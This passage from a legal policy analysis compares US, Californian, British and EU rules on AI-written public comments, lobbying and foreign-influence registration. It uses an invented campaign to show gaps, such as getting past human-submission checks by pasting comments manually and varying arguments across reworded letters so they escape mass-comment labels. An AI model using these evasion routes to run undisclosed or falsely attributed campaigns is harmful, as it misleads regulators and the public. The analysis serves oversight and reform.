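In June, Cabaldon accepted three amendments from the Assembly privacy committee. They added the own-use clause and the ban that became section 8319, and replaced the bill's "detection tool" with the verification tool of the AI Transparency Act. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the committee that the amendments had mostly resolved the group's privacy concerns. She still wanted the Public Records Act removed from the bill, but the legislature left it in. She argued that a commenter has only a right to be heard, while someone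 who requests a record has a right to receive it. She had a point, because a reporter whose request an agency wrongly ignores loses the document, whereas one missing comment among thousands may change nothing.

Some local governments wanted people to declare under penalty of perjury that their submissions were genuine. Cabaldon refused, saying he did not want to make it harder for people to prove they were human.

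In March, Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether an agency might violate people's rights if it mistook their messages for AI. Cabaldon agreed that this was a central question and said the legislature would have to consider a safe harbor for agencies that act reasonably, and some recourse for people whom an agency overlooks even if it is right 99 percent of the time. The final law has neither. If an agency misjudged 1 percent of 20,000 genuine messages, it would disregard 200 of them, and any of the senders could complain. An agency that bears the burden of proof and has no official way to test text will probably keep treating every plausible message as human.

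### Why the lobbying law dropped out

SB 1159 originally also covered the Political Reform Act of 1974, the state's lobbying and campaign finance law. The February 18 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), would have excluded AI systems "or other nonhuman entities" from the act's definition of "person". The change was still in the bill when it reached the Senate floor, according to the California Senate's *SB 1159* (2026), but was no longer there by June 9.

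The Assembly committee's analysis does not explain the removal. The closest thing to a recorded reason is a warning from the staff of the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which administers the act. In *Legislative Update*, an April 30 memo to the commissioners, Nakano (2026) noted that the act's definition of "person" includes companies, committees and other organizations. Because these are all nonhuman entities, the bill needed amending to avoid accidentally affecting duties under the act.

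Legislators could have met that concern by deleting three words, as they did for most of the other laws, but dropping the Political Reform Act from the bill may have been simpler. Voters passed the act as an initiative, and a bill that amends it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The final text must also reach the FPPC at least 8 days before passage, or 12 if the previous version did not amend the act, according to CalMatters. The two-thirds requirement was not an obstacle, since no legislator voted against the bill on the floor, but the notice rule would have complicated late changes.

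The change would have made little difference for an AI system that lobbies. The act's definition of "person" lists individuals, businesses, associations and groups of people acting together. The list does not include software, so an AI system has no duty to register or report now and would have had none under the bill. SB 1159 also says that its changes do not imply that "person" includes AI in any other law.

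The words "nonhuman entities" could have let a corporation that hired lobbyists argue that it was no longer a "person" with anything to report, though courts would probably have rejected so drastic a result. Even without those words, an operator might have argued that a message planned and sent by an AI agent came from no person, so nobody had lobbied. The reply is that the operator lobbied, using the agent as a tool. Leaving the definition alone avoided giving operators a new argument, but it also left the act without a rule for lobbying by software.

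### AB 1736 and the client's responsibility

AB 1736 amends the Political Reform Act. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin wrote it and the FPPC sponsored it. It passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 36–0, and the governor signed it on July 13, 2026, as chapter 71, according to Nakano.

The act already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating, or trying to create, a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" toward a proposed legislative or administrative action. It also barred them from causing a message to be sent to certain officials in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who has not consented. AB 1736 extends both bans to lobbyist employers, meaning anyone other than a lobbying firm who employs a lobbyist or contracts with a lobbying firm. The amended section, in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), uses "lobbying employer", which is not the act's defined term, but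 the digest makes clear that it means lobbyist employers. A violation is a misdemeanor.

The law does not mention AI, which is an advantage because a prosecutor does not have to find out whether a model, a template or a person wrote the letters. The prosecutor mainly has to establish whether the people named on the letters consented, which their testimony can usually show.

AB 1736 also addresses part of what went wrong in the net neutrality case, where only the vendors paid penalties, not the companies that funded them. In California, a client with a lobbyist can now be in violation of the ban too. It would still be hard to convict a client that did not know its vendor had invented supporters. But a client that has seen warnings and done nothing is now at greater legal risk, so it has more reason to check whether the supporters are real.

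The ban probably does not cover messages to regional bodies such as air districts. It lists elected state officers, legislative officials, agency officials and candidates for state office, whom a bill summary from the California State Assembly (2026) describes as "state officials". The ban on faking public support does not list recipients, but it applies only to legislative or administrative action, and the Political Reform Act defines administrative action as the work of state agencies. If AB 1736 had been in force in 2025, it would probably not have applied to the emails that prompted much of the debate in Sacramento. Section 8319 would have applied to emails sent without consent, but only if someone could prove the use of AI.

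### The invented campaign in California

Suppose the trade group in the invented campaign opposes a rule proposed by a California state agency, and both laws are in force. The 400 emails go to the legislature's staff, and the 20,000 comments go to the agency under names from the firm's contact list.

If the 400 emails go out in the firm's own name, they impersonate no one, and neither AB 1736 nor section 8319 forbids them. SB 1159's new definitions do not affect them, because a letter to a legislator's office is not a records request or a comment in a covered proceeding. Whether anyone has to report the emails depends on the ordinary tests in the Political Reform Act.

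If the people on the list approved the 20,000 comments, the campaign is lawful under both statutes. Each comment counts as one person's ordinary participation, even if that person spent only a second on it. The agency would have to accept all of them, and neither law would require anyone to tell it that the trade group had paid.

If the firm used the names without asking, the outcome depends on who the client is, which agency receives the comments and how the firm produced them.

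| Names used without consent | Section 8319 | Extended ban in AB 1736 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade group has a lobbyist | Firm probably violates it; no stated penalty | Covers the trade group; misdemeanor |
| Trade group has no lobbyist, and the firm is not a lobbying firm and employs none | Firm probably violates it; no stated penalty | Does not apply |
| Comments go to an air district instead | Firm probably violates it; no stated penalty | Probably does not apply |
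| Trade group has a lobbyist, but the firm uses no AI | Does not apply | Covers the trade group; misdemeanor |

The client in the second row can still avoid criminal liability under the lobbying law by buying the whole campaign from a vendor outside the lobbying business. Before AB 1736, a client with its own lobbyist could do the same.

SB 1159 would let the agency disregard comments that came from an AI system and not from a person, but the trade group counts as a person and could say that the comments were its own. The agency could sensibly treat all 20,000 comments as one organization's views, answer any serious objection once and ignore the names, but it would first have to discover that the names were false. It might learn this from a resident's complaint or by contacting some of the people listed, but SB 1159 does not require it to check.

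## Federal rules and bills on computer-generated comments

No federal law specifies how agencies should handle comments written by software. Agencies have some nonbinding advice from 2021, a comment website that tries to keep out bots but does not check names, and a general duty to consider relevant comments. H.R. 9643, a House bill, would require agencies to check whether a human submitted each electronic comment and to label those that belong to mass campaigns. It would not require anyone to disclose who paid for a campaign. A House committee approved the bill 24 to 19 on July 22, 2026, and every Democrat who voted was against it.

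### What agencies may do now

In its 2021 recommendations, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests that agencies flag comments they identify as computer-generated, or store them separately, and note in the docket that they have done so. ACUS also suggests that an agency say so if it relies on such a comment in a final rule. For mass campaigns, an agency can post only one representative copy of identical comments, or report how many it received.

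ACUS wrote this advice before most people had access to AI writing tools. According to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), ACUS was thinking of software that both writes comments and deals with the agency in a person's place. The bot that filed 1,001 comments in the Idaho Medicaid docket fits that description, but a person who asks a chatbot for a comment and files it herself does not. An agency following the advice today would have to decide for itself whether to flag that person's comment.

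Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, uses a CAPTCHA, a short test meant to tell people from programs. ACUS recommended in 2021 that the site keep it and that agencies with their own comment sites consider something similar. The test only checks how a comment is submitted. It can slow down a simple script, but a person who pastes in a chatbot's text will pass, and a capable AI agent may too. The site also accepts anonymous comments and does not check names.

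### Why an agency cannot discard a comment because AI wrote it

Section 553 requires an agency to consider the relevant matter that commenters present, with no exception for matter generated by software. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them.

Suppose a small manufacturer asks a chatbot to check an agency's cost estimate, the chatbot finds that the agency left out the cost of installing the equipment, and the manufacturer submits a comment saying so. The omission is real no matter who noticed it. If the agency deleted the comment as machine-written and adopted the rule unchanged, a court could find that it had ignored an important objection. The manufacturer might not have to sue, because another company challenging the rule can often rely on an objection that somebody else put in the docket.

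An agency has more freedom to discount a claim that rests on the commenter's word. One of the Idaho bot's comments cited more than 35 years of experience as a social worker. An agency that doubts such a claim can ask for support and give the claim little weight if it gets none, as it could with a human writer. It can also answer 5,000 copies of an argument with a single response. But it has to look at a comment before deciding how much weight to give it.

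An agency's best argument for ignoring a comment altogether would be that an AI agent filed it on nobody's behalf, so it did not come from an "interested person." California's SB 1159 puts a similar exclusion in state law, but section 553 has no equivalent. The argument would also be hard to use because a docket rarely shows whether anyone directed the software.

### AI-written comments at the IRS

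The July 2026 GAO report is the most detailed official account of how one agency handles AI-written comments. It examines tax regulations, which the Treasury Department and the IRS write together.

In August 2023 the Treasury Department and the IRS proposed a rule on digital asset transactions, and Regulations.gov now shows 44,821 comments on it. IRS officials said that some commenters reported using AI, and GAO confirmed this by reading comments. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. Neither the IRS nor GAO could say how many comments AI had written. GAO does not report how many commenters disclosed using AI, which would at least give a minimum.

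A rule on clean hydrogen, proposed that December, drew 29,989 comments. The IRS received many near-copies because interest groups had given their members templates. The officials said AI causes a different problem, because it words each person's comment differently even when they all make the same point. That leaves staff with more text to read.

IRS officials said they had enough staff at the time to handle both dockets and that the number of comments did not substantially change their schedule. This is evidence against the claim that AI-written comments have already made rulemaking unworkable, but both rules date from 2023, when AI tools were weaker and fewer people used them.

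GAO was more worried about how the IRS would handle future comments. The IRS handbook on writing regulations does not cover AI or mass campaigns. Officials had no threshold for calling comments a mass campaign, and in January 2026 they said they had no way to identify comments written with AI. The IRS has litigation-support software that can find near-duplicate comments, but had used it on only about five proposed regulations. Officials sometimes found it quicker to sort comments by hand because uploading them and setting up accounts takes time.

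GAO recommended that the IRS adopt policies for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, replying that its existing guidelines reflected extensive experience with mass comments and were deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO had the stronger argument because the handbook contains no specific guidance on the subject, though flexibility is a reasonable goal when the technology changes this quickly.

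### How rare are very large dockets?

Most proposed rules attract very few comments. GAO randomly selected 10 tax regulations proposed between January 2017 and February 2026. Half drew 11 comments or fewer, including one that drew none. A rule on religious exemptions from health coverage requirements drew 11,050, and none of the others drew more than 129.

Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, report in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that dockets across the government also rarely receive 100,000 comments. Two recent exceptions were a proposal by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on federal grants and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count as a resident. Earlier versions of both rules had attracted little attention, but the new ones were much more controversial, which is a simpler explanation for the surge than AI.

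The comment counts shown on Regulations.gov were unreliable for a while. The form asked anyone who attached a file how many people or organizations it represented, and the site added the answer, which could be any number up to 999,999, to the docket's total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on the OMB proposal, but the true figure was a little over 164,000.

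The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026, and relabeled the count six days later. People had been able to inflate a docket this way without using AI or false names.

A check that applies to every docket will mostly affect proceedings with a dozen commenters, none of whom is causing a problem. If a badly designed identity check makes a mine operator give up, the agency might lose the only comment that would have pointed out a mistake.

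### What H.R. 9643 would require

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act on July 13, 2026. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, then offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This section describes the replacement text.

An agency would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted each electronic comment, and do so when the comment arrives rather than in a later investigation. The bill leaves the method to OMB guidance, due 240 days after enactment. A better CAPTCHA might satisfy the requirement, or OMB could recommend one of the stronger methods of proving that a user is human, which a later section covers.

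The agency would also have to make a reasonable effort to determine whether each comment belonged to a mass campaign. If so, it would have to add a label, readable by both people and software, to the public copy. The bill calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and states that it does not affect how agencies consider them.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would also have let an agency post one copy of a mass comment, or one of its variations, with a count of the rest. Comer's substitute dropped that provision. Agencies could still defend posting a sample without Congress's express permission, because ACUS had already suggested the practice and the existing law on electronic dockets requires agencies to post comments only as far as practicable.

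Every agency would have one year from enactment to adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments, and 60 more days to put the policy online, where practicable. GAO would have two years to report on how to identify computer-generated comments, what effect they have, how common they are and how common they are likely to be five years later.

Under that schedule, agencies would have to decide how to treat computer-generated comments a year before GAO advised them on how to recognize such comments. They could revise their policies later, but they might at first commit to handling comments that their staff could not reliably identify.

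### Who drafts and who submits

The bill has separate tests for a comment's submission and its substance. A comment is computer-generated if software, including AI, "primarily" generated its substance. Either a person or an AI system can write a comment, and either can submit it, so there are four combinations.

| Drafted by | Submitted by | Example | Would it pass the human check? | Is it computer-generated? |
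|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | A nurse writes and files her own comment | Yes | No |
| AI | Human | A rancher files a comment that a chatbot wrote for her | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot supplied the substance |
| Human | AI | A blind retiree dictates a comment, and his AI agent fills in the form and sends it | Unclear | No |
| AI | AI | A firm's AI agents write and file comments | Probably not | Yes |

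The human check reveals little about who wrote a comment. The rancher is human and submitted her comment, so the agency would have done its duty without learning that a chatbot was involved. The bill also would not require a label, even if a chatbot supplied every argument, because the labeling duty covers only mass comments and hers is a single comment.

If she had given the chatbot the facts and the argument and asked it to write them up, the comment would not be computer-generated, because the substance would be hers. The text might look the same in both cases, so an agency would have to ask her how she wrote it, and the bill does not require agencies to do so.

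The retiree has the opposite problem. He wrote every word, but a program clicked the submit button. The sensible reading is that he submitted the comment and used the agent as a tool. But that doesn't help an agency whose check takes place on a web page, where his agent and a spammer's bot may behave the same way.

The bill requires an agency to verify "whether" a human submitted a comment, but it does not specify what happens to a comment that fails the check. The required policies must address computer-generated and mass comments, and the retiree's comment is neither. The agency could reject his comment, mark it or treat it like any other. Rejecting it would be risky if it made a significant point, because the bill does not change section 553.

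The bill refers to a "human being" rather than a "person", a term that would include companies. When an employee files a company's comment, her click presumably satisfies the test. If the company's AI agent files it, the comment still legally belongs to the company, which is not a human being.

### Would the bill catch 20,000 reworded letters?

Under the bill, a mass comment must be part of an organized campaign in which many different people or groups submit comments that are "identical, or substantively identical". The form letters in the clean hydrogen docket would easily meet this requirement. Letters that a language model has worded separately are harder to classify.

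Whether the definition covers reworded letters depends on the meaning of "substantively". They fall within it if the word means that the texts make the same argument, however much the wording differs, but outside it if the word means that the texts are the same apart from small changes, such as a new greeting or an added sentence. A staff memo, the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026), describes the comments as "identical or nearly identical in substance", which favors the broader reading. The bill as introduced is some evidence for the narrower one, because its sampling provision referred to variations on "standardized but not identical language".

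Even the broader reading would miss a campaign that varied its arguments. Suppose the firm in the invented campaign gives its agents a list of 20 objections and has them use three in each letter. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so 20,000 letters would average about 18 per set. Letters from different sets could share objections, but few people would call a letter about cost, safety and deadlines identical in substance to one about cost, privacy and paperwork. The agency would see many small groups of similar comments, as it would in a lively public debate.

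The agency would also need evidence that somebody had organized the letters, because thousands of people can independently object that a rule costs too much. Labeling all of their letters as part of a mass submission would give the public false information about people who had never heard of a campaign. The bill requires only a reasonable determination, so a cautious agency would probably label just the obvious form letters. A campaign that paid for rewording would then avoid the label that honest campaigns using templates received.

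Agencies could reduce this problem by asking each commenter whether an organization helped write or send the comment, though H.R. 9643 does not require them to ask. Some people would lie, but established advocacy groups would have good reason to tell their supporters to answer truthfully.

### The 2024 bill and the 2026 vote

Higgins had sponsored an almost identical bill two years earlier, when the issue was not partisan. He introduced it on March 5, 2024, and the committee approved it two days later, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024). The vote was 31 to 9, with all 21 Republicans who voted in favor of the bill and Democrats split 10 to 9, according to a roll call sheet from the House Oversight Committee (2024).

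The House passed the bill on May 6, 2024, without a recorded vote. The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke in favor of the bill, which he saw as support for a rulemaking process under attack. He said agencies sometimes received the same paragraph thousands of times, and the bill would let them post one sample while still reporting the total, so the volume of public feeling would stay visible. Higgins stressed the human check as a way to keep automated comments from hiding what real people thought.

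The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee removed nearly everything the two men had praised and approved a new version by 9 votes to 0 in November 2024, according to its *Committee Record* (2024). The rewritten *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) dropped the human check, the labels and the agency policies. It kept the GAO study and called for annual OMB reports over five years. Those reports would have covered falsely attributed comments, making the bill broader than the House version in that respect. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

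The 2026 bill returned to the House's approach. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer argued that technology had made it easier to comment but left agencies to manage large numbers of mostly identical comments, and that the bill gave them flexibility. This described the bill as introduced better than it described his own substitute, which had removed the power to post a single copy. Higgins said that "no one should oppose this bill" and that the sponsors had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns.

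All 19 Democrats who voted opposed it. Six of them had voted for the 2024 bill in committee: Robert Garcia, Eleanor Holmes Norton, Stephen Lynch, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Melanie Stansbury and Jasmine Crockett. Legis1's member-by-member list does not include reasons for their votes, and no public explanation from the Democrats is known.

One possible reason is that a different administration would now write the guidance. OMB worked for a Democratic president in 2024 but for Donald Trump by July 2026, when its own proposal on grants had attracted one of the largest dockets of the year. A Democrat might reasonably hesitate to let that office tell agencies how to check and label commenters. This is a guess, and it would not explain why nine Democrats voted against the bill in 2024.

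In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the committee vote as the latest action, and no later action is known. Like the two Senate bills on lobbying, H.R. 9643 will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends.

### The invented campaign under H.R. 9643

The bill covers only comments on proposed rules, so it would not affect the 400 emails to congressional staff. It was written for submissions like the 20,000 comments. The firm's AI agents file those comments, so an effective check would find that no human had submitted them.

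The firm could get around this with about 21 more hours of work. Its employee already spends 90 hours on the 20,000 comments. If she pasted in and submitted each one herself, at 20 seconds apiece, she would need about 111 hours. All the comments would then pass, even though AI had written them and nobody had read them properly.

The human check would be much more effective against a lone person with a script. The student who filed 7.7 million fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket would have needed nearly 43,000 hours at the same speed, or more than 20 years of full-time work. A good check can therefore prevent the largest floods of comments but do little about a paid campaign of moderate size.

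H.R. 9643 would not protect the people on the contact list either. The employee is human whether or not those people agreed to the use of their names. The bill does not mention falsely attributed comments, and it gives someone who finds a forged comment no right to have it removed. An agency could still offer removal, as ACUS recommended in 2021.

If the agency recognized the 20,000 comments as a mass submission, it would label them. A reader would learn that someone had organized them, but not that the trade group had paid $60,000 for them. The bill does not require disclosure of who paid, who organized the campaign or whose software wrote the text. In the foreign variant, the label would be the same and would not mention the state-owned company.

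### How agencies use AI to read comments

Several federal agencies already use AI to help analyze comments. These tools can remove duplicates, sort the rest by topic and summarize each group, so that comments about deadlines reach the specialist on deadlines. Using such tools is sensible when a docket has 40,000 comments, especially if AI has varied the wording of many of them.

Unlike some other agencies, the IRS had no AI tool for analyzing comments on its proposed tax regulations. GAO found none in the agency's January 2026 inventory of AI systems. IRS offices outside the Office of Chief Counsel had discussed building one, but Chief Counsel officials said they would first have to assess whether AI analysis met the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act.

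GAO itself used a language model for a less demanding task, analyzing public suggestions for the IRS's 2025–2026 list of priorities. It reported five themes, including housing affordability and the taxation of digital assets. These themes show what people care about, but an agency that has to answer objections needs more detail, such as which sentence of a proposed rule is unworkable and why.

Section 553 does not prohibit agencies from using software to sort comments, so an agency that used AI and answered every significant point would be no worse off legally than one that read every comment by hand. The legal risk is that the software will overlook a significant point. Courts ask whether the agency considered the important objections, and an agency could not excuse a failure to do so by blaming its software.

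Small error rates add up, however. If a docket contains 100 significant points and a tool has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 63 percent. The agency would then be relying on its staff to notice the omission, or on nobody suing over it. Human readers miss points too, and a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same docket, which agencies seldom measure.

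Grouping similar comments can cause officials to miss new information. Imagine that 5,000 people send versions of a form letter and that one of them, an engineer, adds a paragraph showing that a required valve does not fit a common type of boiler. If the software groups her letter with the others and an official reads 50 of them at random, the official has a 1 percent chance of finding hers. A safer tool would compare each letter with the template and show the official whatever the sender had added.

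That method works for form letters because they can be compared with a template. When a model writes each letter from scratch, the wording always differs, and the software has to determine which differences matter. It might treat the engineer's paragraph as another complaint about cost. Officials could have the tool list every distinct factual claim with a link to the original comment, then check the claims themselves, though this would take up some of the time they had hoped to save.

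ACUS has begun to revisit the subject. By November 2026 it had published a request for information (Federal Register document 2026-21742) for a project on how agencies process public comments. Marcum and Paine released a dashboard of docket sizes that month, partly to help people considering a response. New recommendations would not bind agencies, but they could update the 2021 advice for commenters who write with AI but file their comments themselves.

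## Lobbying and foreign-influence registers in Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the European Union (EU) counts a lobbyist's hours to decide who must register, so their rules can cover a firm whose software does nearly all the work. But Britain's foreign-influence scheme usually leaves out firms hired by state-owned companies, and nobody has to join the EU's register just to send an email. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI-written text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

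### Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS) took effect on July 1, 2025, under the National Security Act 2023. Its political influence tier covers work to influence British politics for any foreign government except Ireland's. Its enhanced tier covers a much wider range of activities, but only for countries and organizations that ministers have specified. Those specified so far are from Russia and Iran, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025).

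The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) sets four conditions for registration under the political influence tier: a person has an arrangement with a foreign power, the power directs them, the direction is to carry out political influence activities in the UK, and no exemption applies. A "person" can be a company, and one registration covers all its employees, so a software firm with a single supervisor has the same duty as a lobbying firm with 50 staff.

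A direction is an order or instruction that the person must follow. A request can also count as one if it comes with a reward, a threat or some form of control. In one of the Home Office's examples, a diplomat offers a consultant a free trip to a conference if he makes the case for visa-free travel to senior civil servants. The consultant has to register, but a charity that receives an unconditional grant from a foreign ministry and then lobbies on its own initiative does not. The American foreign-agent law, by contrast, can cover a request made without any reward, threat or control.

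"Foreign power" is also much narrower than the American "foreign principal". It includes governments, their agencies, local authorities and governing parties, but not private companies, opposition parties or the EU itself. Government ownership alone does not make a company a foreign power.

The activities that count are communicating with certain senior people, communicating with the public, and providing money, goods or services. The first covers ministers, members of Parliament and their staff, special advisers and senior civil servants, but not junior officials, most mayors or a department's general inbox. Formal responses to government consultations do not require registration either, because they do not go directly to anyone on the list.

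The firm has 28 days to register and can start work in the meantime. An AI agent could send 400 emails on the first day, and recipients might read and act on them before the register shows who was behind them. Under the stricter enhanced tier, registration is due within 10 days and before any activity begins, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

A registrant must name the foreign power and describe the arrangement, the activities and their purpose. The details required of every registrant do not include how many messages it will send or whether software will write them. A firm must report a new type of activity, but not an increase in an existing one, so it could increase its emails from 400 to 40,000 without updating its entry.

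### A label can replace registration

An article or website that tries to influence British policy does not count as political influence if it is "reasonably clear" that a foreign power directed it. A lobbying firm that publishes articles for a foreign environment ministry must therefore register unless each article states the ministry's role. American law requires the firm both to register and to label the articles.

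The British approach is less burdensome and gives readers the most important fact on the article itself. But it would have revealed less about Clock Tower X, whose plan to influence chatbots became known through its publicly filed contract. In Britain, clear labels could have made registration unnecessary for the websites, and even a registered firm must describe its arrangement but not necessarily publish the contract. If a chatbot then repeated an article without its label, the reader would have no register entry to consult either.

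### Messages sent from abroad

Britain's rules on campaigns run from overseas are clearer than those of the United States. The Home Office treats an email from abroad to a UK minister, or a foreign website clearly aimed at British voters, as activity in the UK. The US Justice Department interprets the American law as covering such messages, but no court has tested that interpretation.

A foreign government that does its own lobbying is exempt, but the exemption does not cover anyone who pretends to be someone else or hides the capacity in which they are acting. If a foreign ministry used AI to write to MPs as invented constituents, the officials responsible could commit an offense even though they had hired nobody. Britain would still have to identify those officials and get them into a British court. American law may not cover this case.

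### Penalties and first figures

Breaches of the political influence tier carry up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum under the enhanced tier is five years. Someone who fails to register commits an offense only if they know that the arrangement is of a kind that requires registration. Subcontractors can be guilty if they reasonably ought to have known that their work was part of an unregistered arrangement, but they have no general duty to investigate who is directing them.

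The public register had 11 entries on March 5, 2026, eight months after the scheme began, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (Jarvis, 2026). One of the first entries came from Groze Consulting, a small firm run by a former ambassador. The Guardian reported that the firm was working for Bosnia and Herzegovina. The American foreign-agent register is much longer, but the two are hard to compare because the American law covers private foreign clients and is decades older.

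The public total is also incomplete because the Home Office (2025) withholds entries that could harm commercial interests or endanger someone, and publishes enhanced-tier entries only if they concern political influence. Critics told The Guardian that companies could use such exceptions to stay out of public view. In June 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the government refers suspected offenses to the police where appropriate, but did not say how many it had referred. An annual report, due as soon as practicable after June 30, 2026, is meant to give total registrations, charges and convictions.

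### The register of consultant lobbyists

Britain's domestic lobbying register is far narrower than its foreign one. The Transparency of Lobbying Act 2014 applies to businesses that are paid to communicate with ministers or permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each department) on someone else's behalf. Companies that lobby for themselves are exempt, as are businesses not registered for value-added tax and those whose lobbying is incidental to their other work. The register covers only 4 percent of lobbyists, according to a Transparency International estimate in Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* (2026).

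The 2014 Act covers messages "made personally to" a minister or permanent secretary. On the more natural reading, "personally" describes who receives the message, not who writes it, so an AI-written email to a minister would count. A firm that mainly sold software might argue that an AI agent does nothing personally, but the firm would have a better chance with the exception for incidental lobbying.

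On July 9, 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, recommended replacing this system with a single digital register for everyone who lobbies the government, including companies' own staff. The register would show the public lobbyists' clients, funding and meetings. The commission also proposed raising the maximum fine tenfold to £75,000, according to Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown* (2026). These changes would close the loopholes for incidental lobbying and VAT, but Unlock Democracy also wants Parliament to make the lobbying of its own members more transparent. On November 24 the Labour MP Phil Brickell was still urging his government to act, in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*, which Geoghegan (2026) published.

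### The EU Transparency Register

The EU's register is based on a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Commission (which proposes laws). It covers activities meant to directly or indirectly influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, including meetings, responses to consultations, communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives and commissioned research. It does not cover people acting in a strictly personal capacity.

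This definition would cover almost everything in the invented campaign, including the parts that American lobbying law excludes. It depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out or how long it takes. A registered firm must name its clients, list the main policies it is trying to influence and report its revenue from each client as a range.

But the agreement is not a law that binds lobbyists directly, so the institutions enforce it by withholding access. A lobbyist generally has to register before meeting a commissioner or getting a long-term pass to the Parliament. The register's managers can remove a registrant that breaks the code of conduct, but they cannot fine it. The threat of losing access works well on consultants who need to meet officials in person. A firm whose AI agents only send emails and file comments may never need a pass or a meeting, so it has little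 to lose by staying off the register.

### The proposed directive on foreign interest representation

In December 2023 the Commission proposed a directive that would legally require people and organisations to register if they lobby in the EU on behalf of a non-EU government or a company whose actions can be attributed to one. Like the Transparency Register, the proposal defines lobbying by its purpose, so it would cover online campaigns as well as meetings. It would also apply to attempts to influence national governments.

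Firms would register in a member state and keep records of their clients, contracts and payments. Under the Commission's text, a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 1 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. There would be no prison terms. The Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the directive can take effect, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

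Civil-society groups objected that a register of foreign-funded advocacy could stigmatize organizations that receive grants from abroad, and that governments elsewhere could cite it to justify harsher laws. The Commission replied that its proposal covers services performed for a foreign state, not foreign funding as such, and would not label anyone a foreign agent. The distinction is sound in principle but difficult to apply when a grant pays for a specific campaign. Britain's scheme has the same difficulty and resolves it according to whether the funder attached conditions.

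### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates how people make and use AI systems, regardless of the message or who pays for it. Three of the duties in Article 50 could affect AI-written advocacy. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date they start to apply.

Under the first duty, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a parliamentary aide replies to an email and an AI agent answers her questions, she should learn that it is not a person. It is less clear whether a single email with no further exchange counts as interaction.

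Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can recognize it, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. A mark stored in a file disappears when someone pastes the words into a web form, and rewording can weaken a mark built into the choice of words. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply.

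The third duty falls on deployers, the people or companies that use an AI system in their work. They must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, which could include text on a campaign website or in an opinion article. The duty does not cover a private email, because it is not published. It probably does not cover a consultation comment either, because the comment's main purpose is to persuade officials, even if it appears online.

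Even a campaign website can avoid the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written draft and answers for its mistakes, but an advocacy firm could easily meet its conditions too. The Act sets no minimum time for the review, and the supervisor in the invented campaign could read a few articles a day far more carefully than 20,000 comments. Someone would then be responsible for the text, but readers would not know that AI had written it.

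For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Full compliance would still not reveal the principal. For example, readers could learn from a label that AI wrote an article without learning that a foreign ministry had paid for it.

### The invented campaign with a foreign client

Suppose the foreign variant of the invented campaign targets a regulation in Britain or the EU, sending its emails to legislators' staff and its comments to a public consultation. As under the American law, much depends on whether the state-owned company acts for itself or on its government's orders.

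| Part of the campaign | American foreign-agent law | British FIRS, political influence tier | EU Transparency Register | Proposed EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails for the company's own business reasons | Covered, but a commercial exemption probably applies | No registration | Covered, but emails alone do not require registration | Probably not covered |
| Emails ordered by the ministry through the company | Firm must register | Company must register | Covered, but emails alone do not require registration | Firm would probably have to register |
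| Comments ordered by the ministry | Firm must register | Formal responses do not require registration | Covered, but comments alone do not require registration | Firm would probably have to register |

In the British version, the company has to register if the ministry ordered the emails, because the company has the arrangement with the foreign power. The software firm does not have to register, but it would commit an offense by sending the emails if the company had failed to register and the firm knew, or reasonably ought to have known, that registration was required. Since subcontractors have no general duty to find out who is behind their work, a firm faces less legal risk if it asks few questions, much like the broadband companies that funded the fake net neutrality comments.

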